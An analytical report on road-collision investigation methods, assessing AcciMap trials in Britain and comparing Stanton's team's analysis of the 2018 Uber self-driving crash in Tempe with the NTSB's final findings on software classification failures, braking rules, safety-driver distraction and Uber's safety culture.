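The RAC Foundation asked TRL, a transport research company, to assess AcciMap before the British trial. TRL already ran a study of fatal crashes on England's main roads, with data from police files. Barrow, who worked for TRL, placed the study's data fields on AcciMap's eight levels. About three-quarters of the placements were on the two lowest levels, and fewer than 4 per cent were on the three highest. Barrow concluded that AcciMap was useful for finding system failures in individual collisions, but warned that investigators would often have to rely on judgement at the upper levels.

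In one of Barrow's examples, a vehicle breaks through a roadside barrier. An analyst might reasonably blame the design standard when the real fault was poor installation. If the analyst makes the same assumption in every similar case, the repeated result will look like a pattern. Barrow recommended that expert panels review doubtful links and that investigators mark unknowns on the chart. Barrow also pointed out that AcciMaps of road collisions had stopped at the impact, so they would miss lessons about injuries and emergency care. Barrow added that it was difficult to compare many AcciMaps without common categories.

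Investigators in three police areas (Devon, Cornwall and Dorset; Humberside; and the West Midlands) then used AcciMap on 37 collisions from 2017 to 2019. They chose recently closed cases with plenty of information, which tended to be fatal or very serious. Stanton combined their charts, which contained 1,656 factors, or about 45 per collision. Of these, 1,063 had contributed to a collision, and 593 were protective, meaning they could have made it less likely or less harmful. Almost 60 per cent of the factors were above the two lowest levels, and about a third were on the three highest, so the investigators had clearly looked well beyond what a police file usually contains.

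It is less clear that all these factors affected the collisions. The contributory factors include the withdrawal of a government campaign on driver fatigue and the lack of a crash-test rating scheme for motorcycles. Both applied across the country, including on the many journeys that ended safely. Stanton accepts that such influences are far harder to prove, but also describes the deeper conditions as "both necessary and sufficient for collisions to occur". They cannot be sufficient if most people travel under the same conditions without crashing.

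Stanton's network analysis has a similar problem. It counted links that the investigators had drawn after Stanton trained them to look for influences at the higher levels. The analysis identified legislation and regulation as the most influential factor, and Stanton took this as support for the systems approach. The result reflects how the investigators understood the collisions, so it cannot independently confirm that they were right.

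The project did produce the classification scheme called for in the 2019 comparison. Stanton sorted the 1,656 factors into 19 categories, including standards, training, road design and work patterns. None of the categories is specifically for attention, distraction or expectations, so the scheme does not fix AcciMap's weak coverage of cognitive factors.

Stanton also reported three tests of reliability and validity:

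- To test validity, Stanton compared the investigators' classifications with those of their trainer, who was Stanton. The measure was a correlation on which 1 means perfect agreement, and the median for AcciMaps was above 0.8. This shows that the investigators had learned the method as Stanton taught it. It does not show that the trainer's answers were correct.
- To test reliability over time, Stanton compared the investigators' work at two training sessions about two months apart. The median was again above 0.8. The second session included a refresher on the same case studies, which may have helped.
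- To test agreement between analysts, a second person sorted the factors from five of the collisions into the 19 categories. The two analysts agreed 90.6 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance, was 0.64, a level that Stanton calls substantial.

These results are encouraging for a method that previously had only medium ratings, and Stanton asks for further verification. The third test began after the factors were on the charts, so it could not show whether two people would find the same ones. A more demanding test would give the same crash file to several investigators who had not worked together and compare the AcciMaps they drew. *Using actor maps and AcciMaps for road safety investigations* (Stanton, Box and colleagues, 2023, *Safety Science*) reports the work. The three police-area investigators and the project's manager were among its authors, so this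 evidence comes from inside the project.

The RAC Foundation released Stanton's findings on 29 June 2022, the day the government announced a Road Safety Investigation Branch. The Department for Transport's *Creation of a Road Safety Investigation Branch* (2022) describes a body independent of government and the police that would study collisions by theme and cover self-driving vehicles. The government later cancelled the branch. The minister pointed instead to the Automated Vehicles Bill, which provided for investigations of incidents involving automated vehicles (Victims' Commissioner, *Letter from Minister for Roads and Local Transport on the cancellation*).

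AcciMap may have a limited role in the revived branch. Greenwood (2026), in *Road Safety Investigation Branch*, told Parliament on 8 June that the department had commissioned a project in November 2025 to develop options, and expected its report by the end of June. The department had not settled how the branch would operate, but intended it to look for risks in large datasets and data from connected vehicles. AcciMap is strongest at studying single collisions in detail. In 2022, the RAC Foundation's director, Steve Gooding, proposed mostly thematic reviews of many cases, with closer investigation of some, such as crashes involving highly automated vehicles. AcciMap would suit those closer investigations, provided the branch had investigators with the time and access to gather evidence from companies and regulators.

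## What did the final investigation confirm, correct and add?

In its final report, the NTSB agreed with Stanton's team that the crash had causes well beyond the safety driver. Its investigators also showed that the software had failed differently from how the team described, and they had interviews and company records that the team never saw.

### Why the software did not brake

The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead. She was already in the road, about 10 feet from the median.

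Uber's ADS classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted where the object would go, using its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. The usual goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the ADS treated it as stationary. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that whenever the ADS changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. It reclassified Herzberg repeatedly, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road.

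| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Stationary or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
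| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; ADS plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; ADS suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds; ADS plans to slow gradually |

The ADS never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the person's observed speed and direction, and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

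Uber's braking rules then limited the ADS's deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and its jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, to 5 metres per second cubed. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the ADS treated the situation as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second, so that it could check for a false alarm or the safety driver could take over. If it could still avoid the collision after that second, it braked up to its limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

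The earlier confusion mattered because, by a rough calculation that is not the NTSB's, the ADS could have stopped within its own limits if it had recognised by 2.6 seconds before impact that Herzberg was crossing. At that point the car was travelling at 44.6 mph, or 19.9 metres per second. Under the jerk limit, it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking, during which it would have covered about 26 metres and slowed to 15 metres per second. Stopping from there would have taken another 15² ÷ (2 × 7), or 16 metres, for a total of about 42 metres. The NTSB put the car 243 feet (74 metres) from the impact point at 3.9 seconds, which leaves about 48 metres at 2.6 seconds.

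At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had only about 20 metres left. If the ADS had started braking immediately, within the same limits, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. The one-second suppression made little difference by itself, because the car could not have stopped within those limits anyway. The car was physically capable of braking harder. Police measured an average deceleration of 0.92 g on that road, and if the car had immediately braked at that rate, it would have needed roughly the remaining distance to stop.

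The classifications come from Uber's own data. The NTSB checked the car's speed and movements against Volvo's separate recorders and found them consistent.

### Corrections to the 2019 analysis

The final report confirms that the ADS's own rules, not the disabled Volvo AEB, held back the braking. Stanton and colleagues had confused the two. They also wrote that the automation had identified the pedestrian, but it had classed her as a bicycle.

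The team also wrongly stated that Uber switched off Volvo's system to avoid an erratic ride. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that the two companies' systems were incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. Concern about false alarms was the reason for the one-second suppression. Volvo was more involved than the team's STAMP-CAST analysis implies, because it gave Uber the access it needed to turn the Volvo systems off automatically.

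Volvo simulated what its own system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and angle of crossing. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. With no response from the driver, the car missed Herzberg in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. In several of the misses, slowing the car gave her time to walk clear.

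These results are a best case, because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The car was also travelling at about the 43 mph limit of the system's pedestrian function. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it, which makes Volvo's general conclusion more credible.

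The final report corrects several other details:

- **The alarm.** The team's analyses have the ADS giving no warning. It did sound an alarm, but only 0.2 seconds before impact.
- **Testing guidance.** The AcciMap shows Uber with no guidance on how to run its tests, but SAE had published guidelines for testing prototypes on public roads in March 2015. They set no performance criteria but did cover operator training and oversight.
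- **Lighting.** Contrary to the team's account, five of the six nearby street lights were working, and NTSB investigators who visited at night found that they lit Herzberg's path well enough for a driver to see her.
- **Fatigue.** Vasquez had been driving for about 45 minutes and had had a seven-hour opportunity to sleep the night before. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, which weakens the case for treating eight-hour shifts as a cause.
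- **California.** San Francisco was one of five places where Uber was testing at the time of the crash, so the move to Arizona was not the permanent departure that the AcciMap suggests.
- **Herzberg's death.** She died at the scene, not in hospital.

The testing guidelines matter most to the systems analysis because they affect the top of the AcciMap. Uber had some relevant guidance available, so it is more useful to ask why nobody required the company to follow it.

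### The safety driver and her employer

Records from the streaming service showed that Vasquez's account was playing a television programme from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., throughout the entire drive. Her phone was outside the inward-facing camera's view, so the NTSB combined these records with the direction of her gaze. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue during the first loop. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet, but its logs show no input during the last 19 minutes.

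The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and the agency calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. That estimate seems cautious, because at the deceleration police measured, the car needed only about 22 metres to stop. The driver therefore had closer to 2.5 seconds, less the short time the brakes take to build up force.

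The visibility test is weaker evidence. A police officer driving the car towards the site could see a colleague dressed like Herzberg from 637 feet away, but the driver was going 5 mph and knew a pedestrian would be there.

The NTSB described Vasquez's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. She could still respond to a clear prompt. About 19 minutes before impact, the ADS warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If she had taken that long again, Volvo's 2.5-second warning might have come too late without automatic braking.

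These details answer some of the questions about her experience and the display that follow from the perceptual cycle model, but they do not establish what she expected the car to do if someone crossed in front of it. Uber had trained her on the system's limitations, and she told investigators that she routinely encountered jaywalkers, so she had reason to know that she needed to watch the road.

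Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, saying that a new tablet had simplified the recording and that the change let it run more cars. The NTSB found that this increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed someone who could have spotted a hazard or discouraged phone use.

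Supervisors could have used the inward-facing cameras to check on operators but rarely did. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed nine, so managers knew about the problem before the crash. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

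The final investigation changes the conclusion of the team's STAMP-CAST analysis, which found more failures of control than of feedback. Uber had a rule against phones and a camera that could reveal violations, but almost no routine way for that information to reach a supervisor. The company also had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations was responsible for safety despite having no experience of safety management.

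### One probable cause or many?

The NTSB named a single probable cause: Vasquez failed to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It said Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg was impaired and crossed away from a crosswalk, and that Arizona's transport department provided insufficient oversight.

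Like an AcciMap, the NTSB's full list of factors runs from the people on the road to the state government, but the NTSB ranked them. In *Death By Uber 4*, a critique of the investigation, Marc Green, who has worked as an expert witness, objects that this ranking contradicts the agency's own analysis. Green argues that if people are predictably bad at watching reliable automation, then those who created the task had more time and knowledge to prevent the crash than the person doing it. Green suspects that the NTSB simply chose the human failure closest to the impact. But Herzberg's crossing and the software's failure were just as close, and the agency called the crossing a contributing factor and left the software's failure out of its causal statement.

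This is a good objection to the ranking, although the NTSB criticises the software's design elsewhere in its findings. Green's stronger claim, that looking away "had no effect on the outcome", goes too far. An attentive driver would have had at least a chance to slow down, even if many might have reacted too late to an unexpected pedestrian in dark clothes. Green also names Herzberg's crossing as a major cause, which again emphasises an individual at the scene.

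Carl Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, avoids choosing a main cause. Macrae, a researcher at Nottingham University Business School, coded 48 official, company and press reports on the crash and grouped the risks into five kinds:

- structural: how failures in one part of the system spread to others
- organisational: how people supervise the work and manage safety
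- technological: what the equipment can and cannot do
- epistemic: what people know or fail to know about the system
- cultural: shared values and habits.

The classification failures prevented the ADS from predicting Herzberg's path, which delayed its response until its braking rules prevented a stop. The last safeguard was a person whom Uber seldom monitored. Macrae also found that Uber could put new software on public roads before it had passed a defined set of track tests, and that employees with safety concerns could not halt testing. An AcciMap could include both facts, but Stanton's team did not have them.

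Macrae intended the framework for AI systems generally, including medical ones, but calls it provisional because it comes from one accident. Some of the evidence about Uber's culture comes from press interviews with current and former staff, so it is less reliable than the ADS records.

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

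### Recommendations and what followed

Stanton and colleagues derived 21 potential recommendations from their AcciMap, covering all eight of its levels. The NTSB issued six: two to the federal regulator NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to Uber, and one to the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state officials. The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause but addressed all its recommendations to organisations.

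| Subject | Stanton and colleagues | NTSB | Action by November 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the car | Two testers with dual controls, swapping tasks | No specific recommendation | Uber restored the second person |
| Volvo's AEB | Leave it on | No specific recommendation | Uber kept it on during automated driving |
| Company risks | Analyse tasks, workload, and human and technical risks | Complete a safety management system | Uber created a safety department and began the system |
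| State permission | New laws and compulsory permits | Applications with risk plans, reviewed by experts | Arizona made no change |
| National and international rules | New standards for design and testing | Compulsory safety self-assessments, evaluated by NHTSA | Self-assessment remained voluntary |
| Driver attention | One person always watching the road; phones in the glovebox | Risk plans that cover inattentive operators | Uber installed cameras with live alerts |
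| Detection software | None | No specific recommendation | Uber changed its path prediction and braking |
| The crossing place | Fence off the median and improve lighting | None | Tempe replaced the brick path with rocks and added signs |

The two lists agree on outside approval and on managing risk within the company. Stanton's team was more specific about the car and the road. Uber adopted two of the team's main ideas, a second tester and working AEB. This does not show that the team influenced the company, because Uber had resumed testing with both in December 2018, before the RAC Foundation published the team's report.

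The team does not propose monitoring safety drivers' attention. Keeping a phone in the glovebox removes one distraction, but a driver can still stop paying attention. The team's list also includes nothing on how the ADS should track or predict pedestrians. Both issues were central to the final investigation.

Uber's changes addressed these problems. The new camera sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also removed the one-second suppression, let the ADS brake to soften an impact, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. It changed the frequency of its radars to make them compatible with Volvo's, so the original conflict could have been solved.

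In Uber's simulation for the NTSB, the revised software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself, on a crash it already knew about. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Neither result shows how the system would have performed at 45 mph on varied roads.

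Government action was uneven. Pennsylvania issued testing guidance in July 2018, and officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced it. For testing above 25 mph, the guidance called for either a second operator or enhanced training for a single one. Permits were voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state had obtained one. In Arizona, other companies could still test in November 2019 exactly as Uber had. In her 2019 law review note *The Wild, Wild West*, Alexandra DeArman also urged Arizona to act, proposing that the legislature create a task force with power to regulate the industry.

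The NTSB cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations, and its case page lists the six it made but not their outcomes. In 2021 NHTSA began requiring companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. This gave NHTSA information after a collision, but the NTSB had asked it to evaluate companies' safety plans for testing. Uber had expected to finish its safety management system by 2024, but agreed in December 2020 to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer of automated vehicles.
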